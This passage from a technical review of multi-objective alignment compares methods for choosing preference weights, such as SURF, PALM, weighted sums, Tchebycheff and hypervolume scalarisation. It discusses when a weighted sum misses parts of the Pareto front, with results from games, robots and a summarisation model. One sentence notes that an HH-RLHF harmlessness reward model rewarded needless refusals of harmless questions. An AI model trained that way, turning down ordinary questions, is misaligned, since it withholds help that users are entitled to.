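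Jiang and colleagues showed why the repetition matters using a simple quadratic problem, where they kept the front fixed and changed only how unevenly the weights moved along it. After one measurement, the error in the estimated curve grew roughly in proportion to a measure of the unevenness, but after refinement the unevenness had almost no effect on the error.

### Results in games and summarisation

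Deep Sea Treasure, a game that trades treasure against time, is a severe test because many evenly spread weights produce nearly identical policies. Jiang and colleagues added a KL penalty and allowed stochastic policies so that a weighted sum could reach the whole front. They compared SURF with even weights, rewarded soups and two other methods that adapt the weights. Optimistic Linear Support picks the next weights according to how much the solutions found so far might still be improved, and UMOD fits a model of the front to spread out new points.

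| Method | Hypervolume (thousandths) | Distance from the front, IGD (hundredths) | Coefficient of variation | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 1.83 | 4.51 | 1.09 | 17.2 |
| Optimistic Linear Support | 3.69 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 26.9 |
| UMOD | 3.85 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.4 |
| Rewarded soups | 3.10 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 1.04 |
| SURF | 3.87 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 1.45 |

The soups average the parameters of the two end policies, which happens to give the most even spacing, but their points lie off the front. SURF's spacing is slightly less even, and its points are about three times closer to the front by IGD. Much of SURF's advantage over even weights comes from even weights being a poor baseline, since UMOD nearly matches SURF's hypervolume. SURF still spaces the points more evenly than UMOD and takes less time.

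The gains were smaller and noisier in MO-Mountaincar, where a neural network learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill while balancing speed against effort. With six points, SURF's coefficient of variation averaged 0.44 over eight runs, compared with 0.73 for even weights. SURF also had the highest hypervolume, 1.11 compared with 0.99 for UMOD, but the standard deviations were about 0.2, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

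The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, to summarise Reddit posts, with scores for summary quality and faithfulness and a KL penalty of 0.05. All policies started from one trained at equal weights for 10 epochs. The baseline then trained six policies for 12 epochs each at w = 0, 0.2, …, 1. SURF started from the baseline's policies after five of those epochs and ran seven rounds of one epoch each, moving only the four middle weights. The two end policies were the same for both methods.

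| Measure | Even weights | SURF | Rewarded soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.30 ± 0.17 | 1.69 ± 0.26 |
| Hypervolume | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 | 0.75 ± 0.30 |
| Hypervolume without the KL penalty | 4.00 ± 0.30 | 4.24 ± 0.35 | 0.95 ± 0.30 |

SURF roughly halved the variation in spacing with the same number of epochs per point. The evidence for a better hypervolume is weaker, because the gain is 7% and the standard deviations measure variation across ten batches of 64 prompts, not across repeated training runs. A second run with another random seed might produce a different ranking. The prompts also came from the training split, so the results don't show how even the spacing would be on new posts.

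It is also unclear how much the even spacing would matter to someone reading the summaries. Lee and colleagues used the same two reward models with LLaMA-2-7B and found so little conflict between them that many points in their sweep were dominated. The SURF experiment used a different base model and a penalty a quarter as strong. Either difference could have produced a longer front, but the coefficient of variation ignores length, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

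Jiang and colleagues also tried SURF with Tchebycheff scalarisation (see "Scalarisations that can reach the missing parts").

### Three or more objectives

The theory and the algorithm cover only two objectives. With three, the weights fill a triangle and the front is a surface, so the speed becomes an area density, which measures how much of the surface a small patch of weights covers. Jiang and colleagues define this density but leave a practical method for future work.

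For a single prompt, the earlier derivation extends to three objectives. If D₁ = r₁ − r₃ and D₂ = r₂ − r₃, the area density is

√(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) × det Cov(D₁, D₂) / β²

where det Cov is the determinant of the covariance matrix, Var(D₁) Var(D₂) − Cov(D₁, D₂)². Dividing by β² instead of β means that a weak penalty can make the coverage even more uneven. The density is also zero wherever D₁ and D₂ are perfectly correlated. A patch of weights then covers no area at all, and moving the weights within it traces at most a line.

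Correcting the unevenness is also harder on a surface. Points on a curve have a natural order, so each has at most two neighbours, and SURF can add up the distances between neighbours and invert the cumulative distance. Points on a surface have no such order, and many rearrangements of the weights produce the same even density. Estimating the density also takes more policies (66 instead of 11 on a grid of tenths), and SURF would have to retrain nearly all of them each time it moved the weights.

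### Whether even spacing is the right goal

Even spacing makes the most sense when people choose a trade-off by looking at examples. They may not know what they want until they see it, and an evenly spaced set of examples covers the front without large gaps and with few near-duplicates. Even spacing would also make a slider more pleasant to use, because each notch would change the scores by about the same amount. The slider's position would then represent how far along the front a trade-off is, not how important an objective is.

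People who know their preference weights want a policy that scores well at those weights, however far it is from its neighbours. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) pursues this goal with PALM, an algorithm that builds a small set of policies in which, for every choice of weights, at least one policy comes within a set tolerance of the best possible scalarised return. PALM starts from a grid that is finer where a weight is small, trains a new policy only where the existing ones can't be shown to suffice, and then removes redundant policies. Kim and colleagues report that its sets generally came closer to the best return than sets of the same size from evenly spaced or random weights.

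The two goals put the weights in different places. For a single prompt, giving someone who wants weight w the best policy for a nearby weight u costs them approximately

½ × (w − u)² × Var(D)/β

To keep the worst such loss as small as possible, the weights should be packed in proportion to the square root of Var(D)/β. Even spacing packs them roughly in proportion to Var(D)/β itself, which overcorrects. These are the results for six policies in the three-answer example at β = 0.25, always including both corners:

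| Goal | Four middle weights | Largest loss at any weights |
|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.014 |
| Even spacing on the front | 0.28, 0.43, 0.57, 0.72 | 0.011 |
| Smallest worst loss | 0.26, 0.43, 0.57, 0.74 | 0.008 |

The loss is largest in the middle with even weights and near the ends with even spacing. The differences are small compared with the best penalised return, which is at least 0.47 for every choice of weights. Someone who can state exact weights would therefore notice little difference, even though the even-weight points look badly spaced on a plot.

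Neither goal accounts for how many people want each trade-off. Suppose 90% of users put more than 0.8 of their weight on helpfulness. In the same example, that region is only 12% of the front, so even spacing would put most of the policies on trade-offs that few people request. A developer with usage data could place more policies in the popular region by using SURF's option of uneven fractions. Without such data, a developer who chooses even spacing is still assuming something about users, that equal lengths of the front deserve equal attention.

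That assumption also depends on the reward models, because rescaling one reward changes which points count as evenly spaced. Equal differences in score may not be equally important either, since the step from a dangerous answer to a borderline one can matter far more than an equal step between two safe answers. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness model rewarded needless refusals, so with even spacing, some of the trade-offs on offer would have been different degrees of refusing harmless questions.

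Kim and colleagues point out that stated weights are also an unreliable guide to what users want. A user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may ask for (0.75, 0.25) and find that the resulting policy isn't what they meant. Showing that user a few well-separated policies would help more than finding the exact optimum for weights they are unsure about.

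## Why a weighted sum can miss parts of the front

SURF and PALM choose preference weights carefully, but both rely on a weighted sum. A weighted sum can't select an unsupported point on the Pareto front with any choice of weights, so a finer grid or a different Dirichlet distribution won't help. How much this matters for a language model depends on whether people care about its average scores or about each answer.

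### Supported points and the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points contains the points themselves and every weighted average of them. With two objectives, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives can only select points on the hull's outer edge.

To see why, take a point p and suppose that some average of achievable returns, λ₁q₁ + … + λ_K q_K, beats it on every objective. The λs are non-negative and sum to 1. Then for any preference weights w,

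λ₁(w · q₁) + … + λ_K(w · q_K) = w · (λ₁q₁ + … + λ_K q_K) > w · p

The left side is an average of scalarised returns. An average can exceed w · p only if at least one of its terms does, so some q_k has a higher scalarised return than p. This holds for every w, so no weights select p.

The converse also holds. If no average of achievable points beats p on every objective, the hull doesn't overlap the region of points that beat p on every objective. Both are convex, so a line separates them (or a plane, with three objectives). The slope of that line gives non-negative weights at which p has the highest scalarised return. A point on the front is therefore supported exactly when no such average beats it on every objective.

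In the three-answer example, the average of A (1, 0) and C (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which beats B (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. B is therefore unsupported. Every Dirichlet draw is a choice of w, so B never has the highest reward during training.

A better compromise would be supported but could still be hard to find. An answer scoring b on both objectives is on the front for any b above 0, but it is supported only if b is at least 0.5. At b = 0.51, it has the highest weighted sum only when the helpfulness weight is between 0.49 and 0.51, which covers 2% of uniform draws. The number of objectives also matters. With three objectives, and three extreme answers that each score 1 on one objective and 0 on the others, a compromise scoring 0.4 on all three is supported. It has the highest weighted sum when every weight is below 0.4, which happens in 4% of uniform draws.

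### How much the missing point is worth

Hypervolume and scalarised return give different assessments of B's value. The table compares three sets of policies for the same example by their hypervolume, with the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), and by the best scalarised return available at each w, averaged over uniform weights.

| Available policies | Hypervolume | Average best scalarised return |
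|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| A, B and C | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| A, C and every random mixture of them | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Adding B to A and C increases the hypervolume by a 0.4 × 0.4 square. It doesn't change the average best scalarised return, because the best return in every row is still the larger of w and 1 − w.

A measure based on scalarised returns therefore can't reward a method for finding unsupported points. It even penalises a model that gives B at equal weights, which is why the switch had a higher average than the steered model earlier. Hypervolume does reward finding B, whether or not anyone wants it.

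*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses a mining example to show when a weighted sum is appropriate. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. If it only wants to maximise revenue, the market prices are the weights, and the mixed site may never be the best choice. But the owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. No weighted sum describes that preference, so comparing scalarised returns would wrongly treat the mixed site as worthless.

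### Why random mixing fills the dents

B is on the front only if the model must always give the same answer. Language models normally sample their answers, and Zhong and colleagues use this to prove that a weighted sum can reach the whole front. The argument has three steps:

1. Take two policies. For each prompt, use the first with probability p and the second otherwise. The result is still a probability distribution over answers, so a model that can represent every distribution can represent this one.
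2. Returns are averages, so the new policy's returns are p times the first policy's returns plus 1 − p times the second's. The set of achievable returns therefore contains the whole line between any two of its points, which makes it convex.
3. A convex set is its own hull. If an average of returns beats some point, a policy exists that achieves this average, so the point wasn't on the front. Every point on the front must therefore be supported.

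In the three-answer example, that policy is the coin toss between A and C. Once the model can randomise, B is no longer on the front, so it doesn't matter that a weighted sum misses it.

Zhong and colleagues also apply step 2 to the KL-penalised reward and to the DPO objective, where it isn't exact. Both depend on the logarithm of an answer's probability, and the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms. The conclusion still holds because step 2 underestimates how well a mixture does. With β = 0.25 and a reference model that gives each answer a third of the time, always giving A has penalised returns of (0.725, −0.275), and always giving C has (−0.275, 0.725). Step 2 predicts that a coin toss between A and C gets 0.225 on each objective, but it gets 0.399 because it stays closer to the reference model.

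DPO requires a different mixture, which averages the two policies' log probabilities and then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. For each preference pair, the mixture's gap in log probability is the average of the two policies' gaps. Its loss is therefore at most the average of their losses, so the front has no dents in this case either.

### The same argument for sequences of decisions

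Step 1 chooses a policy once and keeps it for the whole answer. For problems with many decisions, one can avoid that initial choice by working with the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. Jiang and colleagues define it as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum over steps t of γᵗ × [1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, otherwise 0]

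where γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The return on objective m is the sum of μ(s, a) r_m(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, so it is linear in μ. A set of non-negative numbers μ(s, a) is a valid occupancy measure if, for every state s′,

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

Here ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The equation counts visits to a state as either starts there or arrivals from another state. It is linear, so any weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. The occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, and so do the returns.

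Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, study problems with finitely many states and actions. They prove that if policies can randomise, the achievable returns form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Maximising the weighted sum at every choice of positive weights then finds all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others. If policies must be deterministic, it can miss some Pareto-optimal policies.

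For a language model, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. To reproduce a mixture token by token, the model has to weight each policy by how likely it is to have written the text so far. Suppose one policy starts its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. An equal mixture starts with "Sure" half the time, and after that word it gives the first policy's next-token probabilities a weight of 0.9. Equal weights at every token would give a different policy, which might start a full answer and finish with a refusal.

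### Limited networks, greedy decoding and merged models

The proof assumes that the model can represent any mixture. Zhong and colleagues think this is reasonable because a language model can assign any probability to any token. That is plausible for one prompt, but the same small adapter has to produce the right mixture for thousands of prompts. Lee and colleagues treat the assumption as an idealisation.

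Dents caused by a limited network need not lower average scores, because the developer can randomise outside the network. For each request, the developer could randomly give a conditioned policy the weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* shows that mixtures of the policies found by a weighted sum can match or beat any other policy, as long as the mixed policies are neighbouring points on the hull. If B scored (0.8, 0.8), for example, mixing A with C would be worse than B, and the right mixtures would be A with B and B with C.

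Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token, so a given prompt always gets the same answer. This brings back the dent for a single prompt but hardly affects returns averaged over many prompts. Suppose the model sees two prompts whose possible answers have the same scores as A, B and C. Answering one fully and refusing the other averages (0.5, 0.5) without any randomness. With N such prompts, replacing two B answers with one A and one C always raises both averages, so a Pareto-optimal policy gives B at most once. The deepest dent shrinks from 0.1 to 0.1/N on each objective. With 100 prompts it is 0.001, too small to notice in an evaluation.

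The survey adapts a similar example from a 1982 paper by White, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, always choosing the third option earns a total of 10 on each objective. Alternating between the first two earns 15.8 and 14.2, so a deterministic policy can also fill in the concave part of the front.

The KL penalty can even make greedy decoding give B. Suppose the reference model gives B half the time and A and C a quarter each. At β = 0.25 and equal weights, B is the most likely answer after training, even though its reward is the lowest. The same is true for any helpfulness weight between about 0.43 and 0.57. At β = 0.1, the reward differences outweigh B's higher reference probability, and B is never the most likely answer.

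Merged models are another restricted family. Rewarded soups made from two experts can only produce models along one path between the experts' parameters, and that path generally doesn't include the policy of picking an expert at random for each request. Merging is at least as good as picking at random where the method's first working hypothesis holds. Where it fails, the front dips below the straight line between the experts, and picking at random would give higher average rewards. Users choose the merging proportions directly, though, so they can still reach points in the dip that a weighted sum would skip.

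### When every answer has to be balanced

The mixing argument is least convincing when someone cares about individual answers, like the patients who would object to a random choice of medicine.

Suppose a user judges an answer by the lower of its two scores. A and C are then worth 0, and B is worth 0.4. Tossing a coin between A and C gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), whose minimum is 0.5, but the user gets an answer worth 0 every time. The mixing argument covers only the minimum of the average scores, while this user cares about the average of the minimum scores.

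Averaging over prompts has the same problem. A model that fully answers half of a set of dangerous questions and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on harmlessness, but the refusals don't make the full answers safer. A developer who wanted a guarded answer to each question wouldn't get one from this model.

In *The Operable Pareto Front*, Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) study a physical system where averages can be similarly misleading. Their drones carry computing equipment for users on the ground, and the schedule trades delay against energy. Each user connects to at most one drone, and hovering uses 25% more power than flying at the most efficient speed. The researchers cite these features as reasons the achievable set isn't convex, so a weighted sum can miss good schedules. Choosing randomly between two schedules could make the set of average results convex. But every flight has its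 own energy budget, and a low average doesn't stop an individual flight from exceeding it.

A weighted sum can't express a preference for balanced answers, because averaging each reward across answers and then adding the weighted averages gives the same result as adding the weighted rewards for each answer and then averaging. Tchebycheff scalarisation can select B if it is applied to each answer separately (see "Scalarisations that can reach the missing parts").

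Whether a balanced answer is unsupported also depends on how the reward model spaces its scores. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant can't create or remove a dent, but a nonlinear transformation can. Taking the square root of every score in the example leaves A and C unchanged and turns B into (0.63, 0.63). B is then supported, because it has the highest weighted sum when the helpfulness weight is between 0.37 and 0.63.

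### The claim that alignment fronts are non-convex

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that dents in the front are a serious problem for language models, because a weighted sum can only reach points on the convex hull. They consider the problem especially serious in online reinforcement learning, where randomly sampled answers make the returns highly non-linear and non-convex functions of the model's parameters.

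The geometry is correct, but the second claim doesn't show that the front has dents. Returns can depend on the parameters in a complicated way and still form a convex set. Consider a model with one adjustable number for each of the three answers, converted to probabilities by a softmax. The returns are non-convex functions of those numbers, yet they can come arbitrarily close to any point in the triangle between A, B and C.

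Non-convexity in the parameters can still make training harder. A model that gives A 99.9% of the time rarely samples C, so it gets little information about whether C would be better. It may stay near A even at weights that favour C. Training has then failed to maximise the weighted sum, although the policy that maximises it could still be the right one.

Lu and colleagues' experiments point to a training problem too. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems, with rewards for correct, short and clearly explained solutions. They compared three fixed weightings with a method that changes the weights during training. These are the results with GRPO, each averaged over the non-dominated checkpoints from training:

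| Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, balanced | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring short and clear answers | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing during training | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

Changing the weights was useful because it matched the best accuracy with shorter and clearer solutions. But even on a front with dents, no policy can dominate one that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, so if the fixed-weight policies really are dominated, they did not reach their own optima. A method that had reached a dent would have found a new trade-off between the supported points, without dominating any of them.

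The comparison isn't a strict test of dominance, because the table shows averages over several checkpoints, and length in tokens isn't the reward the model trained on. Still, the results fit an explanation that Lu and colleagues also give, that some objectives are easier to learn than others. The model quickly learned to write short solutions but needed more training to improve accuracy. With fixed weights, training kept optimizing an objective that had stopped improving.

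### Straight stretches

A weighted sum can fail to select a particular trade-off even when every point on the front is supported. In the three-answer example, every point on the straight line from A to C has the same weighted sum when the weights are equal, and a training run returns only one of the tied policies. Qiu and colleagues say that a weighted sum finds every Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that each one is among the maximisers for some weights.

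*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable scalarised return is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights. In the three-answer example, this return is the larger of w and 1 − w, so as w goes from 0 to 1 it falls linearly from 1 to 0.5 and then rises linearly back to 1. C is optimal on the first piece and A on the second, and the optimum jumps from C to A at w = 0.5.

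Exact training at 11 evenly spaced weights would therefore give five copies of C, five copies of A, and an unpredictable policy at equal weights. Random draws don't help, because a Dirichlet distribution has zero probability of producing the exactly equal weights at which the policies tie.

As explained earlier, the KL penalty removes the tie by giving each choice of weights a single best policy. That policy also changes continuously with the weights. If the reference model gives A and C equally often, training makes A more likely than C by a factor of

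exp((2w − 1)/β)

A is three times as likely as C at w = 0.637 when β = 0.25, and at w = 0.527 when β = 0.05. With a weak penalty, most of the mixtures therefore still fall in a narrow range of weights, where the point moves fastest along the front.

Using many prompts also breaks up straight stretches of the front, because the weight at which two responses tie differs between prompts. The average scores can then change gradually even if every response is either a full answer or a refusal. A smooth front is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to compromise within a response.

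### A test with deterministic agents

Shah and Jeewa tested how many points a weighted sum misses in November 2025. They used a version of Deep Sea Treasure in which a submarine chooses between ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are further away. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward of each action in each state. For both the weighted sum and Tchebycheff scalarisation, Shah and Jeewa trained a separate agent at each of 11 weight settings, for 400,000 steps. Pareto Q-learning uses no weights, and keeps sets of non-dominated values in its table so that it can learn many policies in one run. The results are averages over ten random seeds:

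| Measure | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Sparsity | 343.79 | 259.81 | 10.02 | 8.76 |
| Distance from the front (IGD) | 4.12 | 3.61 | 0.14 | 0 |

The weighted sum found only the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, as the theory predicts for a front that curves inwards. Its hypervolume was still 97% of the maximum. The reference point is at a time penalty of 50, so the most valuable treasure alone accounts for about 770 of the total. Sparsity and IGD show the missing points much more clearly.

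Pareto Q-learning may have found the whole front. The treasure it missed has a value of 24 and is 13 steps away. In the standard version of the game, another treasure has a value of 16 and is 9 steps away. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the closer treasure is worth slightly more (6.89 against 6.78) and takes less time to reach, so the missed treasure is dominated.

This experiment confirms the limitation for agents that follow one fixed route, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum would give worse averages if agents could randomise. One point the weighted sum missed has a discounted treasure value of 13.71 and a time cost of 8.33. Going for the most valuable treasure on 72% of trips and the nearest one on the rest gives the same average treasure value at an average time cost of 6.5. Similar mixtures also do better than every other treasure in between.

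Tchebycheff scalarisation should be able to find unsupported points, yet it found only one more policy than the weighted sum. One likely reason is that Q-learning adds up rewards step by step, but the Tchebycheff score of a total is not the sum of the scores of its steps. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, an agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), for the ideal total of (3, 3). This total has a perfect score of 0, but the scores of the two steps add up to −3.03. An agent that relies on step-by-step scores can therefore reject a good route.

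Both kinds of scalarised agent also found some treasures during training and later lost them. Shah and Jeewa suspect that scalarisation favours certain regions of the front. The weighted-sum agent loses treasures in the dent because they aren't optimal at any weights, so it abandons them as its policy improves.

The ranking reversed in Four-Room, a larger game with three objectives, where agents collect shapes of different kinds. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the number of states. With 64 weight settings, the weighted sum had a hypervolume of 71.4 and Tchebycheff scalarisation had 49.0. The weighted sum also found more distinct policies, though the paper's counts differ (14 and 11 in the text, 12 and 9 in a table). Four-Room's true front is unknown, so nobody can say how many unsupported points each method missed. Tchebycheff scalarisation can reach such points in theory, but that didn't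 guarantee a better front in practice.

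## Scalarisations that can reach the missing parts

Under a weighted sum, a large gain on one objective can make up for a loss on another, so two extreme answers can beat a compromise at every choice of preference weights. Tchebycheff scalarisation doesn't allow this. It measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point z on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and counts only the largest:

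T_w(J) = max_m w_m (z_m − J_m)

A lower T is better. The ideal point usually combines the best achievable value of each objective, so no policy reaches it if the objectives conflict.

### Why a corner can touch a dent

With two objectives, points with the same value of T form an L, and all better points lie above and to the right of its corner. Lowering T slides the L towards the ideal point, and the rule selects the last policy that the L touches. Any straight line through B (0.4, 0.4) has A (1, 0) or C (0, 1) on its better side, but an L with its corner at B has neither, because A and C are each worse than B on one objective.

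The same argument works for any Pareto-optimal point p that lies below z on every objective. With weights proportional to 1/(z_m − p_m), all of p's weighted shortfalls are equal. A policy with a lower T would need a smaller shortfall than p on every objective and so would dominate p, which is impossible.

With z at (1, 1), the three answers compare as follows:

| Answer | Shortfalls | T at (0.5, 0.5) | T at (0.7, 0.3) |
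|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| C | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

B has the lowest T when the helpfulness weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. That range covers 25% of uniform draws, 16% of draws from Dir(0.5, 0.5) and 57% of draws from Dir(5, 5). A developer can therefore keep the Dirichlet draws and change only the formula that combines the rewards.

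The weights here set the ratio of the shortfalls, not an exchange rate between objectives as they do in a weighted sum. With weights of (0.75, 0.25), the target is a helpfulness shortfall one third the size of the harmlessness shortfall.

This is useful even on a front without dents. If a policy can mix A and C at random, applying the rule to its average scores at weights (w, 1 − w) selects returns of (w, 1 − w). Evenly spaced weights then give evenly spaced trade-offs on a straight front, whereas a weighted sum jumps from one end to the other. However, choosing these mixtures would lower the model's average scalarised return. At (0.7, 0.3), the mixture's weighted sum is 0.58, while always giving A scores 0.7.

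Tchebycheff scalarisation needs an ideal point z, whose position affects which answer wins. Moving z from (1, 1) to (2, 2) reduces the share of uniform weight draws in which B wins from 25% to 11%. The rule also considers only the objective with the largest weighted gap from z. At equal weights, an answer scoring (0.4, 0.9) would therefore tie with B despite dominating it. A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the ordinary weighted sum as a tie-breaker.

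### The smooth version

The maximum has a kink wherever two weighted shortfalls are equal, and near a kink the training signal jumps between objectives. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the maximum with

S_w(J) = μ log Σ_m exp( w_m (z_m − J_m) / μ )

This exceeds T by at most μ log M, so a small μ stays close to the original rule. A large μ makes the formula behave like a weighted sum, and the dent becomes unreachable again. In the three-answer example, the share of uniform draws that select B falls as μ rises:

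| μ | Share of draws that select B |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| Above 0.61 | 0% |

A developer has to tune μ, and a suitable value depends on the reward scales.

### Hypervolume scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation measures down from an ideal point. Hypervolume scalarisation measures up from the reference point r, along a direction λ with positive coordinates and length 1:

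H_λ(J) = [ min_m (J_m − r_m) / λ_m ]^M

A higher H is better, and a larger λ_m requires a higher score on objective m to reach the same H. The hypervolume of a set of policies is proportional to the highest H that any of them achieves in a given direction, averaged over uniformly random directions. With two objectives, the hypervolume is π/4 times this average.

The rule can select any point on the front that lies above r, including B, but r strongly affects how often it selects each one. It selects B in 75% of directions when r is (−0.1, −0.1), but in only 21% when r is (−1, −1). Dirichlet draws also need an adjustment, because rescaling uniform preference weights to length 1 doesn't give uniformly distributed directions.

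### The constraint method

The constraint method optimises one objective and sets a minimum for the others:

maximise J₁(π) subject to J₂(π) ≥ c

If the model must always give the same answer, any minimum harmlessness c above 0 and up to 0.4 selects B, because A falls below the minimum and C is less helpful than B. Raising c step by step traces the front. The user has to supply a minimum instead of a weight, some minimums may be unachievable, and with many objectives there are many combinations to try.

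The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to maximise J₁ + λ(J₂ − c), raising the multiplier λ while harmlessness is below c and lowering it while harmlessness is above c. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that this objective is algebraically a weighted sum with weights that training adjusts.

Without the constant λc, answers A, B and C score 1, 0.4 + 0.4λ and λ, respectively. B beats A only when λ is above 1.5 and beats C only when λ is below 0.67, so no value of λ selects B. Instead, λ hovers around 1, where A and C tie. A policy that can randomise may then meet the limit by mixing A and C, but only on average.

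### The worst average and the average worst

Reinforcement learning scores one answer at a time. For a weighted sum, this gives the same result as scoring the averages. For Tchebycheff scalarisation it doesn't. Take equal weights, z at (1, 1), and a policy that gives A half the time and C half the time:

- **Scoring the averages.** The returns are (0.5, 0.5), so both weighted shortfalls are 0.25, and T is 0.25.
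- **Scoring each answer.** A and C each have a T of 0.5, so the average is 0.5.

A policy that always gives answer B scores 0.3 under both methods. Scoring the averages therefore favours the mixture, while scoring each answer favours B. The average of the largest shortfalls is never smaller than the largest average shortfall, so scoring each answer is at least as strict as scoring the averages.

Either goal can be reasonable. Someone who wants every answer to be balanced should score each answer, and someone who cares only about overall averages should score the averages. Problems arise when a developer puts the formula into the reward function and then judges the model by its average returns. The table shows the exact optimum at equal weights, with a reference model that gives each answer a third of the time:

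| Reward for each answer | β | Share of B | Return on each objective | Average of each answer's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.25 | 25% | 0.475 | 0.10 |
| Tchebycheff | 0.25 | 53% | 0.447 | 0.21 |
| Weighted sum | 0.05 | 6% | 0.494 | 0.03 |
| Tchebycheff | 0.05 | 96% | 0.404 | 0.39 |

The Tchebycheff reward produces many more balanced answers, but the weighted-sum policies dominate its policies on the usual plot. A researcher who looked only at that plot would conclude that the Tchebycheff method had failed.

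Optimising the averages takes more work. At any moment, only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall affects T, so training has to reward that objective alone until another falls further behind. With the smooth version, objective m gets a share of the reward in proportion to

w_m exp( w_m (z_m − J_m) / μ )

This is again a weighted sum with changing weights, which now depend on the policy's current returns. These returns are hard to estimate for a conditioned policy because, when every prompt has its own Dirichlet draw, a batch usually contains only one answer for each choice of weights. The developer therefore needs a second model that predicts the average return on each objective from the weights. Using the single answer's rewards instead would turn the method back into scoring each answer individually.

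In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) deal with the same gap between averages and individual results. They evolve harnesses (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model) so that the model writes code that both works and resists attacks. If 80% of the programs written with a harness work and 70% are secure, anywhere from 50% to 70% could be both working and secure. The search uses the two separate rates because they show which property failed, but the main reported result is the joint rate.

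### Evidence from known curves, games and robots

Jiang and colleagues tested Tchebycheff scalarisation alongside SURF, their method for spacing points evenly, on two standard non-convex curves. With 16 evenly spaced weights, a weighted sum found only the two endpoints of each curve, while Tchebycheff scalarisation found 16 different points. These were already fairly even, with coefficients of variation of 0.15 and 0.20, and SURF reduced both nearly to zero. The distance from the front hardly changed, falling from 0.0250 to 0.0246 on one curve and from 0.0272 to 0.0261 on the other.

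This confirms the geometry under ideal conditions. The researchers knew the formula for each curve and searched along it almost exactly, so they had no policy to train and no noise, and they knew the ideal point.

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the approach in a harder setting, a game in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. They trained a conditioned policy with PPO, drew preference weights from a flat Dirichlet distribution and combined the objectives with smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. The true ideal point was unknown, so they used the highest reward seen so far on each objective. This estimate rises as the agent improves, which they say can make training less stable.

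Their agent's decisions are deterministic in testing, so random mixing can't fill any dents. The table gives the hypervolume as a fraction of the best possible, averaged over five runs:

| Front | Smooth Tchebycheff with PPO | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and convex, two objectives | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Disconnected and non-convex, two objectives | 0.282 | 0.211 |
| Disconnected and non-convex, five objectives | 0.295 | 0.197 |

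Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation did best on both difficult fronts but still missed about 70% of the hypervolume. Its lead on the two-objective front is uncertain because the standard deviation across runs was 0.213. These problems combine dents in the front with sparse rewards, and a better scalarisation doesn't help an agent that rarely finds the rewarding allocations. In the two-objective problem, for example, the agent often spent resources on an objective without reaching the threshold for any reward.

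The other methods also differ in their learning algorithms, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the scalarisation. The same paper reports that smooth Tchebycheff was more robust than two other nonlinear rules, including ordinary Tchebycheff, on highly non-convex fronts, but it gives no figures for that comparison.

Ambadkar and colleagues are more pessimistic. In February 2026 they described four ways of adding nonlinearity to PPO for simulated robots and other control tasks, all of which failed:

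- **Log-sum-exp.** This combines the objectives' training losses with a formula like the smooth Tchebycheff one. Small values of its sharpness setting made it almost linear, and large values made training unstable.
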